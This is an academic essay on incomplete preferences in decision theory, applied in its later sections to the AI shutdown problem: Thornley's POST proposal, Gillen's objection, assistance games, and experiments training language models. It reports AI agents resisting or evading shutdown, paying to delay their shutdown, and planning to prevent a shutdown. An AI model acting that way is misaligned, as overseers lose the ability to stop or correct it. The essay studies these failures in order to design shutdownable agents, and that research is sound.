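Which job goes with which side of the coin matters under Competitiveness but not under the rival principle, stochastic dominance. Stochastic dominance requires an agent to prefer one lottery to another if, for every possible outcome, the first is at least as likely to yield something at least as good as that outcome, and for some outcome it is more likely to. For example, a ticket that pays $4 on heads and $2 on tails dominates one that pays $1 on heads and $3 on tails, although the second pays more on tails.

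The left box stochastically dominates the right one, and Lederman credits Ralf Bader with observing in 2018 that this is enough to require taking the left box. Miriam Schoenfield had accused people who insist on the left box of having an expected-value fetish, since they demand a choice that is certain not to lead to a better outcome. Bader replied that stochastic dominance does not use expected values.

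The usual definition of dominance needs revising when preferences have gaps. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* gives an example due to Russell. One lottery yields (2, 2) with a probability slightly above 2/3 and (0, 0) otherwise, and another gives equal chances of (2, 0), (0, 2) and (2, 2). The first dominates by the usual definition, yet only the first could yield (0, 0), which is worse than anything the second could yield. Lederman therefore requires that we can divide both lotteries into matching portions of probability and pair them so that every portion of the first yields something at least as good as its partner, and at least one yields something better. The left box also passes this stricter test, because A+ is paired with A and B+ with B.

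The principle may still seem to assume what a defender of Competitiveness denies. In *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, Francis and Gustafsson (2025) try to support the principle with premises she should find easier to accept. Gustafsson has argued elsewhere that gaps are irrational, but here he and Francis consider what would follow if gaps were permissible.

They first reject the argument that she may defer to her better-informed self. Suppose one ticket gives her A+ on heads and A on tails, and another gives her A on heads and A+ on tails. She knows she won't be indifferent between the tickets once she sees how the coin lands, but she should be indifferent now. So she can't always adopt an attitude just because she knows she would have it with full information. Anyone who thinks she may defer when the attitude is a lack of preference has to explain why that case is special.

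Their own argument has three premises. First, her preferences are transitive. Second, if two lotteries have the same outcome in some state, she can ignore that state when she compares them (Savage's sure-thing principle). Third, if one outcome is at least as good as another on every score, she doesn't mind which of them goes with heads and which with tails. The third premise doesn't apply to A and B as a pair, but it applies to each of them paired with the awful job, which scores (0, 0). The argument uses four lotteries over three equally likely states.

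| Lottery | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | A | B | awful job |
| L2 | awful job | B | A |
| L3 | B | awful job | A |
| L4 | B | A | awful job |

L1 and L2 agree in state 2 and swap A and the awful job between the other two states, so she is indifferent between them. The same is true of L2 and L3, which agree in state 3 and swap B and the awful job, and of L3 and L4, which agree in state 1 and swap A and the awful job. By transitivity, she is indifferent between L1 and L4. These agree in state 3, so she must also be indifferent between getting A in state 1 and B in state 2, and getting them the other way round.

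In the boxes example, if we swap the right box's contents so that it holds A on heads and B on tails, she is indifferent to the change. But the left box is better than the altered right box in both states, since A+ is better than A and B+ is better than B. So she must prefer the left box to the original right box.

Someone might object that the premise about heads and tails is already close to stochastic dominance. Francis and Gustafsson reply that the premise concerns only outcomes the agent can compare, and that without it we could do hardly any reasoning from chances. One exception would also lead to others, because if the agent minds which side of the coin gives her B rather than the awful job, but not which side gives her A rather than the awful job, she must also mind how A and B are arranged. This reply seems strong. A defender of the right box has to say either that the agent may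 care whether heads or tails gives her a decent job, or that one of two very plausible principles is false.

### A state-by-state rule that produces a cycle

Bales and colleagues introduce Competitiveness through a stronger idea. Suppose an agent must choose between A+ for certain and a lottery that gives A in one state and B in the other. A+ is never worse, and it is better in the first state, so they find it intuitive that a rational agent must choose A+. The general rule, which Francis and Gustafsson call Strict Statewise Maximality, requires an agent to prefer one lottery to another if its outcome is never worse and is better in at least one state.

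The rule is tempting but leads to a cycle. Francis and Gustafsson use three lotteries, again with three equally likely states.

| Lottery | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | A+ | B | A |
| G2 | A | A+ | B |
| G3 | B | A | A+ |

In state 1, G1 gives A+ and G2 gives A, so G1 is better there. There is a gap between them in the other two states, so the rule ranks G1 above G2. It also ranks G2 above G3 because of state 2, and G3 above G1 because of state 3. Yet all three lotteries give her equal chances of A+, A and B, and each averages about (5.33, 4.33).

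The rule goes wrong by treating a gap as a tie and comparing the lotteries only on the remaining states. Suppose she exchanges G2 for G1. In state 1 she gains a point on both scores. In state 2 she gets B instead of A+, losing 4 points of career and gaining 2 at home. In state 3 she gets A instead of B, gaining 3 points of career and losing 3 at home. The changes cancel out across the three states, but the rule counts only the gain in state 1. Bader tried to make the same objection in 2018, but Francis and Gustafsson point out that his published example doesn't produce a cycle. He told them that an earlier draft had one that did.

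Competitiveness survives, because it only permits choices and doesn't rank lotteries. But it loses some of its support, since Bales and colleagues presented it as the simpler thought behind the stronger rule. Their opening example is also less clear than it looks, because the job seeker might care mostly about her time at home. An even chance of A or B gives her an average of 4.5 at home, while A+ gives her 4, so it isn't obvious that she must take A+.

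### When no possible outcome is preferred

Stochastic dominance resolves the case of the two boxes, but not a harder case that Lederman discovered. His example is a collector of marbles and matchsticks, but the same problem arises for jobs. Suppose job C scores (10, 0), D scores (0, 10), and M scores (4, 4). The job seeker has a gap between M and C, and another between M and D. The recruiter offers her a choice between M and a coin toss that will give her C or D.

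The toss averages (5, 5), so it beats M on both scores. If these two scores alone represent her preferences over lotteries, she prefers the toss. (The contract in *Why Not Subagents?* makes both parties better off on average in the same way.) But the toss will leave her with C or D, and she prefers neither to M.

Lederman's principle of Negative Dominance rules out such a preference. Under this principle, an agent that prefers one lottery to another must prefer some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. The two outcomes needn't belong to the same state, so the principle is weaker than Competitiveness and allows the chooser in Hare's puzzle to prefer the left box. The left box may hold A+, the right box may hold A, and she prefers A+ to A. Changing which job goes with heads doesn't affect C, D and M, so Hare's arguments for the left box don't help here.

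Lederman gives two reasons to accept the principle. First, someone who has no taste for gambling as such should prefer a lottery only because of what she might win. If she doesn't prefer any of the possible prizes to the alternative, it is hard to see what could explain her preferring the lottery. Second, if she is offered a choice between M, C and D and has no preference among them, it seems she may take any of the three. If the recruiter then replaces C and D with a coin toss between them, it would be bizarre if she had to refuse M.

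A follower of the philosopher Isaac Levi would say that she may not take M in the three-way choice. Levi permits an option only if some admissible way of valuing the options ranks it highest. No weight ranks M highest, just as none ranked the policy worth (4, 4) highest. This view removes the oddity but has another odd result, which is that she may choose M when the only alternative is C, or when it is D, but not when both are available. Lederman finds that implausible.

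### The clash with independence

The main theorem in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* shows that, under modest conditions, a defender of Negative Dominance cannot keep the independence axiom and drop only the practice of averaging both scores at once. For the job seeker, the conditions are that she prefers any job that is better on one score and no worse on the other, and that she values a lottery that affects only one score at its average. The proof, adapted to job M, takes four steps.

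1. She is indifferent between M and an even chance of (8, 4) or (0, 4), because only her career score varies and it averages 4. For the same reason she is indifferent between M and an even chance of (4, 8) or (4, 0).
2. By independence, she is indifferent between M and a lottery that gives each of these four jobs with probability 1/4.
3. Replace (0, 4) with (0, 8), and (4, 0) with (8, 0). Both changes are improvements, so by independence she prefers the new lottery to M.
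4. The new lottery contains (8, 4) and (8, 0), and an even chance of those is as good as (8, 2). It also contains (4, 8) and (0, 8), and an even chance of those is as good as (2, 8). By independence, the whole lottery is as good as an even chance of (8, 2) or (2, 8).

So she prefers an even chance of (8, 2) or (2, 8) to M. But she has a gap between M and each of these jobs, so her preference violates Negative Dominance.

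The result holds even if she accepts many trades between career and home, as she will if she considers only weights from 0.3 to 0.7. Within that range, (8, 2) is worth between 3.8 and 6.2, and M is worth 4, so the gap remains. The result requires only a gap on each side of M, one where she would gain on career and lose at home, and the other where she would do the reverse.

She needn't be neutral about risk either, so an extra point can matter less to her the more points she has. One version of the theorem assumes only that every lottery over a single score is as good as getting some job for certain, where that job is strictly between the lottery's best and worst outcomes, and that she is indifferent between any intermediate job and some lottery over a better and a worse one.

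Independence and Negative Dominance don't conflict without some condition on single scores. Lederman shows this with the set of all utility functions that never rank a job below another that it matches or beats on both scores. One function in this set gives 1 to every job scoring at least 4 on both and 0 to every other job. It gives M a utility of 1 and the toss between C and D a utility of 0, so she no longer prefers the toss. But using this set leaves her with very few preferences between lotteries. The same function gives 1/2 to an even chance of (4, 100) or (4, 3), so she doesn't prefer that to M, although she would risk just one point at home for a chance to gain 96.

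### A theory without independence

Lederman explores keeping Negative Dominance while giving up independence. He calls a lottery good if the agent can compare every pair of its possible outcomes, and requires her to value good lotteries at their average. An even chance of (8, 8) or (2, 2) is good and averages (5, 5), so she must prefer it to M. This requirement doesn't extend to an even chance of (8, 2) or (2, 8), which has the same average, because she can't compare those two outcomes. He proves that this rule is consistent with stochastic dominance and Negative Dominance.

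The order Lederman constructs in the proof violates independence in an unusual way. The job seeker is indifferent between M and an even chance of (8, 4) or (0, 4), and between M and an even chance of (4, 8) or (4, 0). Yet she isn't indifferent between M and a coin toss that decides which of those two lotteries she will play. People who keep their Allais preferences can say that a sure $2,400 gives them security that they lose once the payment is uncertain. Lederman sees no similar explanation for the job seeker's preferences. He also has found no formula that generates such an order as simply as a set of utility functions does.

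This violation brings back the problem of planning. Suppose she can choose between the coin toss over the two lotteries and a slightly better version of M, scoring (4.1, 4.1). Lederman's order leaves a gap between these two options, so she may choose the toss. But whichever way the coin lands, she will then face a lottery that is only as good as (4, 4), and she will prefer the improved M. She can foresee this before she chooses. Independence would have ruled out the toss.

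### What each position gives up

| Position | Boxes | M or the toss between C and D | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitiveness | Either | Either | Gives up stochastic dominance and the usual way of valuing bets on one score |
| A set of weighted sums | Left | Toss | Gives up Negative Dominance |
| Lederman's theory | Left | Either | Gives up independence |
| A complete order with one weight | Left | Toss | Has to rank C and D against M |

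Keeping Competitiveness seems to have the worst consequences, because it disrupts choices that don't involve gaps. Choosing between Negative Dominance and independence is harder.

Francis and Gustafsson reject Negative Dominance with an example about pay and holidays. One job package offers $160,000 a year and 35 days off. Another offers an even chance of $100,000 with 55 days off or $200,000 with 5, which averages $150,000 and 30 days. Someone who values both money and days off linearly would presumably prefer the first package, even if she has a gap between it and each possible outcome of the second. The example is persuasive, but probably in part because most people dislike risk and would find five days off a year miserable. They might choose the first package even if its pay and days off were slightly below the second's averages.

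Francis and Gustafsson's explanation of the preference is better than the example. A preference for a lottery must rest on something that favours its outcomes, but this needn't be an overall preference for any of them. Compared with M, C gives the job seeker 6 more points for career and 4 fewer for home, while D gives her 4 fewer for career and 6 more for home. The toss between C and D therefore gives her an even chance of gaining 6 or losing 4 on each score. She can see that this is favourable on both scores without comparing career with home. Francis and Gustafsson criticise Negative Dominance as an overall-ranking fetish because it requires her to care about how whole outcomes rank, and not only about the things that make them good.

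Lederman thinks that people who give up Negative Dominance have a fetish of their own, since they must value a feature of the lottery as a whole. In his strongest case for this, the job seeker can have (5, 5) for certain, or a lottery that gives (4, 4) with probability 0.52 and (13, 1) or (1, 13) with probability 0.24 each. The lottery will probably give her a job that is worse than (5, 5), and it can't give her one that she prefers to (5, 5). But it averages 5.44 on both scores, so she must prefer the lottery if she values lotteries by their averages. This is uncomfortable, but no more so than the fact that a sensible gambler will often accept a bet that she will probably lose.

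He suggests that the preference is easier to explain if some complete ranking is correct but it is indeterminate which. On every weight, the toss ranks above M, and so does at least one of C and D, but which one depends on the weight. The toss would then definitely be better than M, even though it is indeterminate which outcome makes it better. Someone who thinks that C really is neither better nor worse than M, nor equally good, can't use this explanation.

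A complete order avoids the conflict. With a weight of 0.5, C and D are each worth 5 and M is worth 4, so the job seeker prefers the toss because she prefers both of its outcomes. Lederman acknowledges that some people may see his results as further evidence that gaps are irrational, and the results are such evidence for someone convinced of both independence and Negative Dominance.

But completing her order would do little else for the job seeker. If she already values lotteries by their averages on both scores, she takes the left box and the toss, as she would with any weight strictly between 0 and 1. Adopting a weight would add only a ranking of C and D against M. At 0.9 she would rank C above M and M above D, and at 0.1 she would reverse that order. Either ranking would satisfy Negative Dominance, but she has no reason to believe one over the other. She would be inventing a view about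 C and D to explain a preference that her career and her time at home already explain.

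## Whether artificial agents will or should have complete preferences

The job seeker can decide for herself whether to adopt a weight on her career, but an artificial agent gets its preferences from training, so someone else may make that decision for it, or nobody may make it. We can ask whether capable artificial agents will end up with complete preferences and whether they should. "Should" can mean that rationality requires complete preferences, or that people would do well to build agents that have them.

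An argument about what rationality requires doesn't settle what agents will be like. Engineers could build an agent with gaps in its preferences, as people have, even if Gustafsson is right that gaps are irrational, and training might remove every gap even if he is wrong. Thornley relies on this distinction when he answers the money pump argument for artificial agents. An agent with gaps can avoid the loss by making a plan and sticking to it, which Gustafsson thinks is irrational. Thornley replies that an engineer only needs to know whether an agent can do this, and it clearly can. He calls his project constructive decision theory, which means using simple conditions from decision theory as specifications for agents that people will train.

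Ordinary training seems to push towards completeness. In reinforcement learning, an algorithm adjusts an agent's behaviour to earn more reward, which is a single number. The standard model of the agent's situation is a Markov decision process, in which the agent can always tell what state it is in. Every such process has a best policy that never randomizes, so a fully trained agent may always make the same choice from the same options.

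Whether that counts as having complete preferences depends on how preference is defined. Thornley defines it by behaviour, so that an agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X over Y, and lacks a preference if it would sometimes choose each. By that definition, ordinary training tends to produce complete preferences. If preferences are judgments rather than choices, the evidence for completeness is weaker.

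### Preferences only between trajectories of the same length

The main proposal for building agents with incomplete preferences comes from work on the shutdown problem, which is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the button being pressed, and otherwise pursues its goals competently.

Complete preferences make it hard to design an agent that has no reason to cause or prevent its own shutdown. A trajectory is the whole course of an agent's operation, up to its shutdown. If an agent with complete preferences prefers neither a short trajectory nor a long one, it must be indifferent between them. Any improvement to the long one then gives it a reason to prevent shutdown, and any improvement to the short one gives it a reason to cause shutdown. Exact ties are rare, so such an agent will usually have a reason to interfere. An agent with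 incomplete preferences could instead have a preferential gap, which means that it neither prefers one trajectory nor is indifferent between them. It would then still have no preference after a small improvement to either one.

Thornley therefore proposes training agents to have preferences only between same-length trajectories (POST). Such agents have preferences between many pairs of trajectories that last equally long, but none between trajectories of different lengths. A POST agent that cares about paperclips prefers making five in an hour to making four, but has no preference between making four in one hour and a million in two. The job seeker would prefer A to B if A improved enough, but a POST agent is supposed to have no preference between trajectories of different lengths, however much one of them improves.

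### From gaps to allowing shutdown

Thornley responds to the worry that an agent with POST would choose at random whether to resist shutdown by arguing that a competent agent never knows for certain when it will be shut down. Whatever it does, it assigns some probability to an early shutdown and some to a late one, so it chooses between lotteries with the same possible lengths.

He first extends POST to lotteries, so that the agent has preferences only between lotteries that give positive probability to exactly the same lengths. This step needs three more conditions, one of which, Negative Dominance, has the same name as Lederman's principle. He then assumes that an agent with no preference among the possible results of a lottery won't change their probabilities if doing so means accepting a worse version of at least one result and a better version of none.

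Together these imply a condition he calls Neutrality. If two lotteries can have the same lengths, and the first is at least as good as the second given each length and better given at least one, the agent always chooses the first, whatever the probabilities of the lengths. In his example, an agent that wants paperclips can spend one paperclip's worth of effort on resisting shutdown.

| Action | Paperclips if shut down early | Paperclips if shut down late | Chance of late shutdown | Expected paperclips |
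|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 | 3 | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 | 2 | 0.9 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximizes expected paperclips resists shutdown, but a neutral agent allows it, because allowing it yields one more paperclip than resisting, whether the shutdown comes early or late. Thornley proves that a neutral agent which never picks a lottery it ranks below another available one will never resist if resisting would set back its goals in both cases. He thinks resisting nearly always would, since it takes time, energy or computing power that the agent could have used for its goals.

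The argument depends mainly on the assumption about paying to change probabilities, and gaps alone don't support it. Suppose a recruiter will give the job seeker A+ or B+ on the toss of a fair coin, which averages 5.5 on both career and home. If she accepts a small cut in pay and longer hours, he will weight the coin so that she gets A with probability 0.9 and B otherwise. That averages 5.7 on career and 3.3 on home. She has no preference between A+ and B+, and the weighted coin gives her a worse version of each. But she doesn't prefer the fair coin, because the weighted one is better for her career. The same happens with any set of utility functions in which one function ranks the first result higher and another ranks the second higher. As long as the change in probabilities makes each result only slightly worse, one of the functions will favour it.

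So Thornley needs an agent whose gaps work differently from the job seeker's. He argues that it would be strange to let a wheel choose your ice cream one day and bribe the shop to bias the wheel the next, and that training will discourage such bribes. For example, if a robot fetching coffee picks at random between two identical cups, its owner won't want it to pay the barista to make one cup more likely. But the owner is indifferent between the cups, and nobody disputes the principle for indifference. It is an empirical question whether training on such cases would produce the same restraint when the agent has a gap between the options instead.

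### Complete in practice, but without a utility function

Neutrality doesn't rank two lotteries when one is better given an early shutdown and the other is better given a late one. An agent with no view about such cases couldn't make investments. Thornley adds transitivity, a weak form of independence and a way to put utilities for different lengths of time before shutdown on a common scale, and derives a stronger condition, Neutrality+. Under Neutrality+, the agent adds up an option's expected utilities given each possible length and chooses the option with the highest total, ignoring how likely each length is.

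Suppose one action earns the agent's user $1 now and nothing later, while another earns nothing now and $3 later if the agent is still running. The agent adds what the user earns if it is shut down early to what the user earns if it keeps running. This gives 1 + 1 = 2 for the first action and 0 + 3 = 3 for the second, so the agent chooses the second. It behaves like someone who is certain that she can't change her chance of dying at any given moment.

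Such an agent can be reckless. Suppose it can earn $1 legally, with a 99 per cent chance of running long enough to earn another $100, or steal $2, with a 99 per cent chance of being shut down before it can earn the $100. Working brings in $100 on average and stealing brings in $3, but the agent steals because stealing leaves it a dollar richer whether or not it is shut down early. Thornley accepts this and replies that people can shut the agent down and retrain it to care about not stealing.

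Neutrality+ ranks every pair of lotteries that have the same possible lengths. If Thornley is right that a competent agent will face only such lotteries, his agent has gaps only between options that it meets in training and never afterwards, so its preferences are complete in deployment.

This ranking violates independence, however, so no expected utility function yields it. Suppose a fair coin decides whether the paperclip agent gets the choice in the table. If it doesn't, it makes nothing and is equally likely to stop early or late. The agent has to settle its plan before the coin lands. By independence, the coin toss shouldn't change which action is better. But if the agent plans to allow shutdown, a late shutdown most likely means it didn't get the choice, so its average output given a late shutdown falls from 3 to 0.5. If it plans to resist, that average falls only from 2 to about 1.29.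 Given an early shutdown, the averages are about 0.64 for allowing and 0 for resisting. The totals are about 1.14 for allowing and 1.29 for resisting, so the agent plans to resist.

### Gillen's objection

Jeremy Gillen raised a related difficulty in an online debate about Thornley's proposal. In his toy case, an agent first makes an observation, which is lucky with 90 per cent probability and unlucky otherwise. It can then shut itself down (S) or carry on, which gives a good result (L) if the observation was lucky and a worse one (U) if it was unlucky. The agent prefers L to U, but it has a preferential gap between S and each of them because shutting down gives a shorter trajectory.

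Suppose the agent would otherwise shut down half the time, whatever it observes. Gillen points out that it can do better by committing in advance to always shut down when it is unlucky and to shut down about 44.4 per cent of the time when it is lucky.

| Policy | L | U | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down half the time | 45% | 5% | 50% |
| Shut down according to luck | 50% | 0% | 50% |

The overall chance of shutdown hasn't changed, and the agent now always gets L when it carries on, so neutrality requires it to prefer the second policy. *Why Not Subagents?* makes the same move with the random contract between John and David.

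The interference is mild with Gillen's numbers, since a lucky agent lowers its chance of shutdown only from 50 to 44.4 per cent. If good and bad luck were equally likely, the agent would always shut down when unlucky and never when lucky. The overall chance would still be 50 per cent, but the agent would have planned to prevent anyone from stopping it after a lucky observation. Gillen says the same happens when a human holds the button and the agent can press or disconnect it.

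His opponent in the debate, who writes as xuan, noted that Thornley had already discussed cases like this as "managing the news" and acknowledged them as a limitation. Thornley has since given several reasons why cases in which an agent treats its survival as evidence about its situation should cause little trouble. Surviving after allowing shutdown is also good news for the agent, because it suggests that humans will let it get on with its work. Surviving after resisting feebly is stronger evidence of the agent's power than surviving after resisting hard, so an agent that wants such evidence will put little effort into resisting. People can also increase what the agent must give up to resist.

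These replies help with an agent that is unsure of its own power, but they help less with Gillen's case, where the agent loses nothing by changing its policy, or with the coin toss above, where a late shutdown is better news when resistance works more reliably. Thornley could say that an agent which decides only after the observation, or after the coin lands, has no reason to interfere. But his answer to the money pump requires agents that stick to earlier plans. He would need a way for them to keep the plans that prevent losses without also keeping plans like Gillen's.

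Gillen has a more general objection to agents that plan ahead with incomplete preferences. If such an agent picks one acceptable plan at the start and follows it, designers who would accept any of several complete preference orderings could pick one and build it in instead. This seems right for an agent that follows Petersen's rule and foresees everything that matters. It is less convincing against Neutrality+, because the designers can't get the same behaviour by picking an expected utility function.

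### Gaps in the people an agent serves

An agent may also need to deal with incomplete human preferences. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) studies an assistance game, in which a robot tries to maximize a human's utility but has to learn it from her choices. The robot can act, do nothing, or defer to the human, who then lets it act or switches it off.

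If the human is rational, the robot provably always remains under her supervision. If she is only boundedly rational, the robot remains under supervision only if it explicitly models its uncertainty about her utility. A robot that makes a single best guess about what she wants doesn't meet this condition.

Benavoli and colleagues then drop the assumption that she can compare everything. Companies commonly train language models by asking people which of two answers is better, without letting them answer that neither is. Someone who can't compare the answers may pick one today and the other tomorrow. She then looks irrational to the robot, which undermines its reason to defer to her. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that the robot has to allow for incomplete preferences.

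In this argument, the human's preferences have gaps. A robot whose only goal is to satisfy her preferences would have the same gaps, but a robot with other goals wouldn't need to have any.

To address the shutdown problem, Benavoli and colleagues give up continuity. They first show that if the human's preferences about shutdown are independent of her preferences about the task, no robot can be both useful and reliably willing to shut down. Her preferences must depend on her instruction, so that she prefers the robot to stop after "shut down" and to continue after "don't shut down". They then give the instruction lexical priority. The robot compares options by obedience first and considers the task only to break ties, so no amount of useful work can make up for evading a shutdown.

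A lexical order can be complete, so this solution doesn't depend on the robot having gaps in its preferences. But like the job seeker's ranking by career first and home second, it has no ordinary utility function. A familiar drawback is that the robot must prefer a plan that reduces the chance of disobedience by one in a billion, however much work that plan sacrifices. Unless the robot can treat tiny differences in risk as ties, it may spend its time checking that it hasn't missed an instruction. Benavoli and colleagues also acknowledge that such preferences are hard to learn from data about human choices.

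### What neutrality costs

Thorstad (2026) argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that POST has serious drawbacks. He imagines an agent collecting coins on a grid. Its run lasts two steps unless it presses a button that adds three more, which would let it reach a second coin. An ordinary agent presses the button and takes both coins, but an agent with POST presses it only half the time, even if pressing would lead to a thousand coins.

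Thornley can answer that a deployed agent won't face certain choices like this and won't behave at random. But the agent in the paperclip table also loses out, making 1.2 paperclips on average when it could have made 1.8. The proposal can't avoid this loss entirely, because it comes from the same disposition that keeps the agent from resisting shutdown. The loss is worth accepting if agents would otherwise resist shutdown when it matters.

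Thorstad doubts that anyone has shown this. Thornley's theorem assumes that an agent cares only about the results of interfering with its shutdown button, not about the interference itself. An agent that respects human wishes would care about the interference too, at least after someone had asked it to stop. It would also take an urgent request as evidence that carrying on might be disastrous. In the most comprehensive test Thorstad discusses, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them that asking for the next problem would trigger their shutdown. The three most capable models evaded shutdown between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. But when researchers at Google DeepMind told three leading models exactly how to comply, the resistance disappeared.

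That is a fair criticism of the claim that resistance is inevitable. It is weaker against POST as a precaution, since Thornley intends POST for cases where training has failed to produce an agent that respects such requests. People could still switch off an agent that had bad goals but no preference about when it stops.

### Experiments on agents trained to have gaps

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, devised a way to train agents to satisfy POST. An agent goes through the same environment many times, and its reward shrinks each time it repeats a trajectory length. It can't remember its earlier choices, so the only way to avoid repetition is to choose lengths at random. Its reward also depends on how close it comes to the best possible result for the length it chose. Very simple agents trained this way on grids learned to vary the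 lengths they chose and to collect coins efficiently.

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, extended the method to neural networks that play on grids and to language models. They used entropy to measure how randomly an agent chooses between lengths. With two lengths, an agent that always picks the same one scores 0 and an agent that picks each half the time scores 1. After 100 million steps, grid agents with an ordinary reward scored 0 in new environments, and those with the special reward scored about 0.75 and 0.77, depending on the learning algorithm. An agent that chose one length about 79 per cent of the time would score 0.75. The agents with the special reward also collected 74 per cent of the coins available for their chosen length, compared with 64 to 67 per cent for those with the ordinary reward.

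The first results for language models, published in April 2026, were partly an effect of the order in which the options appeared. A model that always takes the first option looks random if the experimenter shuffles the list. The October revision of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reports new experiments in which four larger models reasoned briefly before answering and the experimenters randomized the order of the options.

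The training set had 2,048 prompts. A typical one asks the model to choose when it will shut down and whether to do a better or worse job on some task, such as analysing data for an economist. Training aims to make the model choose at random between the two shutdown times and always do the better job. The researchers tested each model on 500 prompts about new kinds of task and collected eight answers to each. With only eight answers per prompt, a model that chose each shutdown time with probability one half would score about 0.90.

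In a further test, the model could accept lower scores to make a late shutdown more likely. In one prompt, there is a 65 per cent chance of an early shutdown, in which case the work scores 3, and a 35 per cent chance of a late one, in which case it scores 9. If the model spends time on a script that manages its own running time, the chances change to 25 and 75 per cent, but the scores fall to 1 and 7. The expected score rises from 5.1 to 5.5, although the work is worse whether the shutdown comes early or late. A neutral agent would always decline such a trade. The table compares models trained with the special reward to models trained with an ordinary one.

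| Model | Randomness about length, ordinary | Randomness about length, special | Answers that pay, ordinary | Answers that pay, special |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.03 | 0.80 | 87.0% | 67.7% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.02 | 0.76 | 98.4% | 93.4% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 0.06 | 0.65 | 86.1% | 66.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.04 | 0.88 | 94.4% | 75.4% |

Training for gaps clearly changed how the models chose between lengths, and they still picked the better work almost every time. Most of the randomness remained when the options stayed in the same order. The training had a much smaller effect on paying. When the expected gain from paying was only 0.25 to 0.6 points, the special reward lowered the share of answers in which the models paid by 17 to 27 percentage points, but they still paid in 45 to 73 per cent of answers.

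The researchers take the fall as support for the prediction that POST leads to Neutrality. It does provide some support, since no training prompt involved paying to change probabilities. But a model that fully satisfied POST and Thornley's other conditions would never pay in this test. The models came much closer to POST than to Neutrality, as one would expect if an agent can have a gap without satisfying the assumption about paying. They paid to make an early shutdown more likely in at most 2.4 per cent of answers, but mostly still paid when doing so raised their expected score. A neutral agent would refuse to pay to shift the probabilities in either direction.

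General randomness probably doesn't explain the fall. The trained models still paid in 95 to 100 per cent of answers when paying improved the work at one or both shutdown times and worsened it at neither. On the test with small gains, two of them paid less than half the time, which couldn't have happened if training had only pushed their choices towards a coin toss.

### Telling a gap from indifference

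These experiments don't settle whether the trained models have gaps in the sense that matters to decision theory. Each prompt requires the model to pick one of the listed decisions, so it can't answer that it has no preference. Before the special training, the four models nearly always chose the same length for a given prompt, with entropy scores from 0.03 to 0.23. On Thornley's definition, they therefore had preferences between lengths. But a model with a gap could still choose consistently when forced to, by following a fixed habit, as the job seeker did when she took the first job on the list.

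Random choice is ambiguous too, because an indifferent agent might also choose at random. The main tests don't check whether a small improvement to one option, with everything else fixed, settles the choice, but they do give indirect evidence because the scores vary between prompts. One prompt offers work scoring 5 early or 9 late, and another offers 3 early or 6 late. A model that was indifferent at one trade-off between score and time would start to favour the early or late option as the scores moved away from that trade-off. Models that stay close to random across many such prompts look more like agents with gaps in their preferences.

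A direct test would be simple to add. The experimenter would repeatedly offer a model the choice between early work scoring 5 and late work scoring 9, in both orders, then raise the late score to 9.5, and then to 10. If the model still chose at random each time, but always took 10 over 9 when both came late, it would have a gap on Thornley's behavioural definition. To create indifference instead, Thornley describes training an agent to choose at random between two lotteries, but to always choose one of them once it gets any better.
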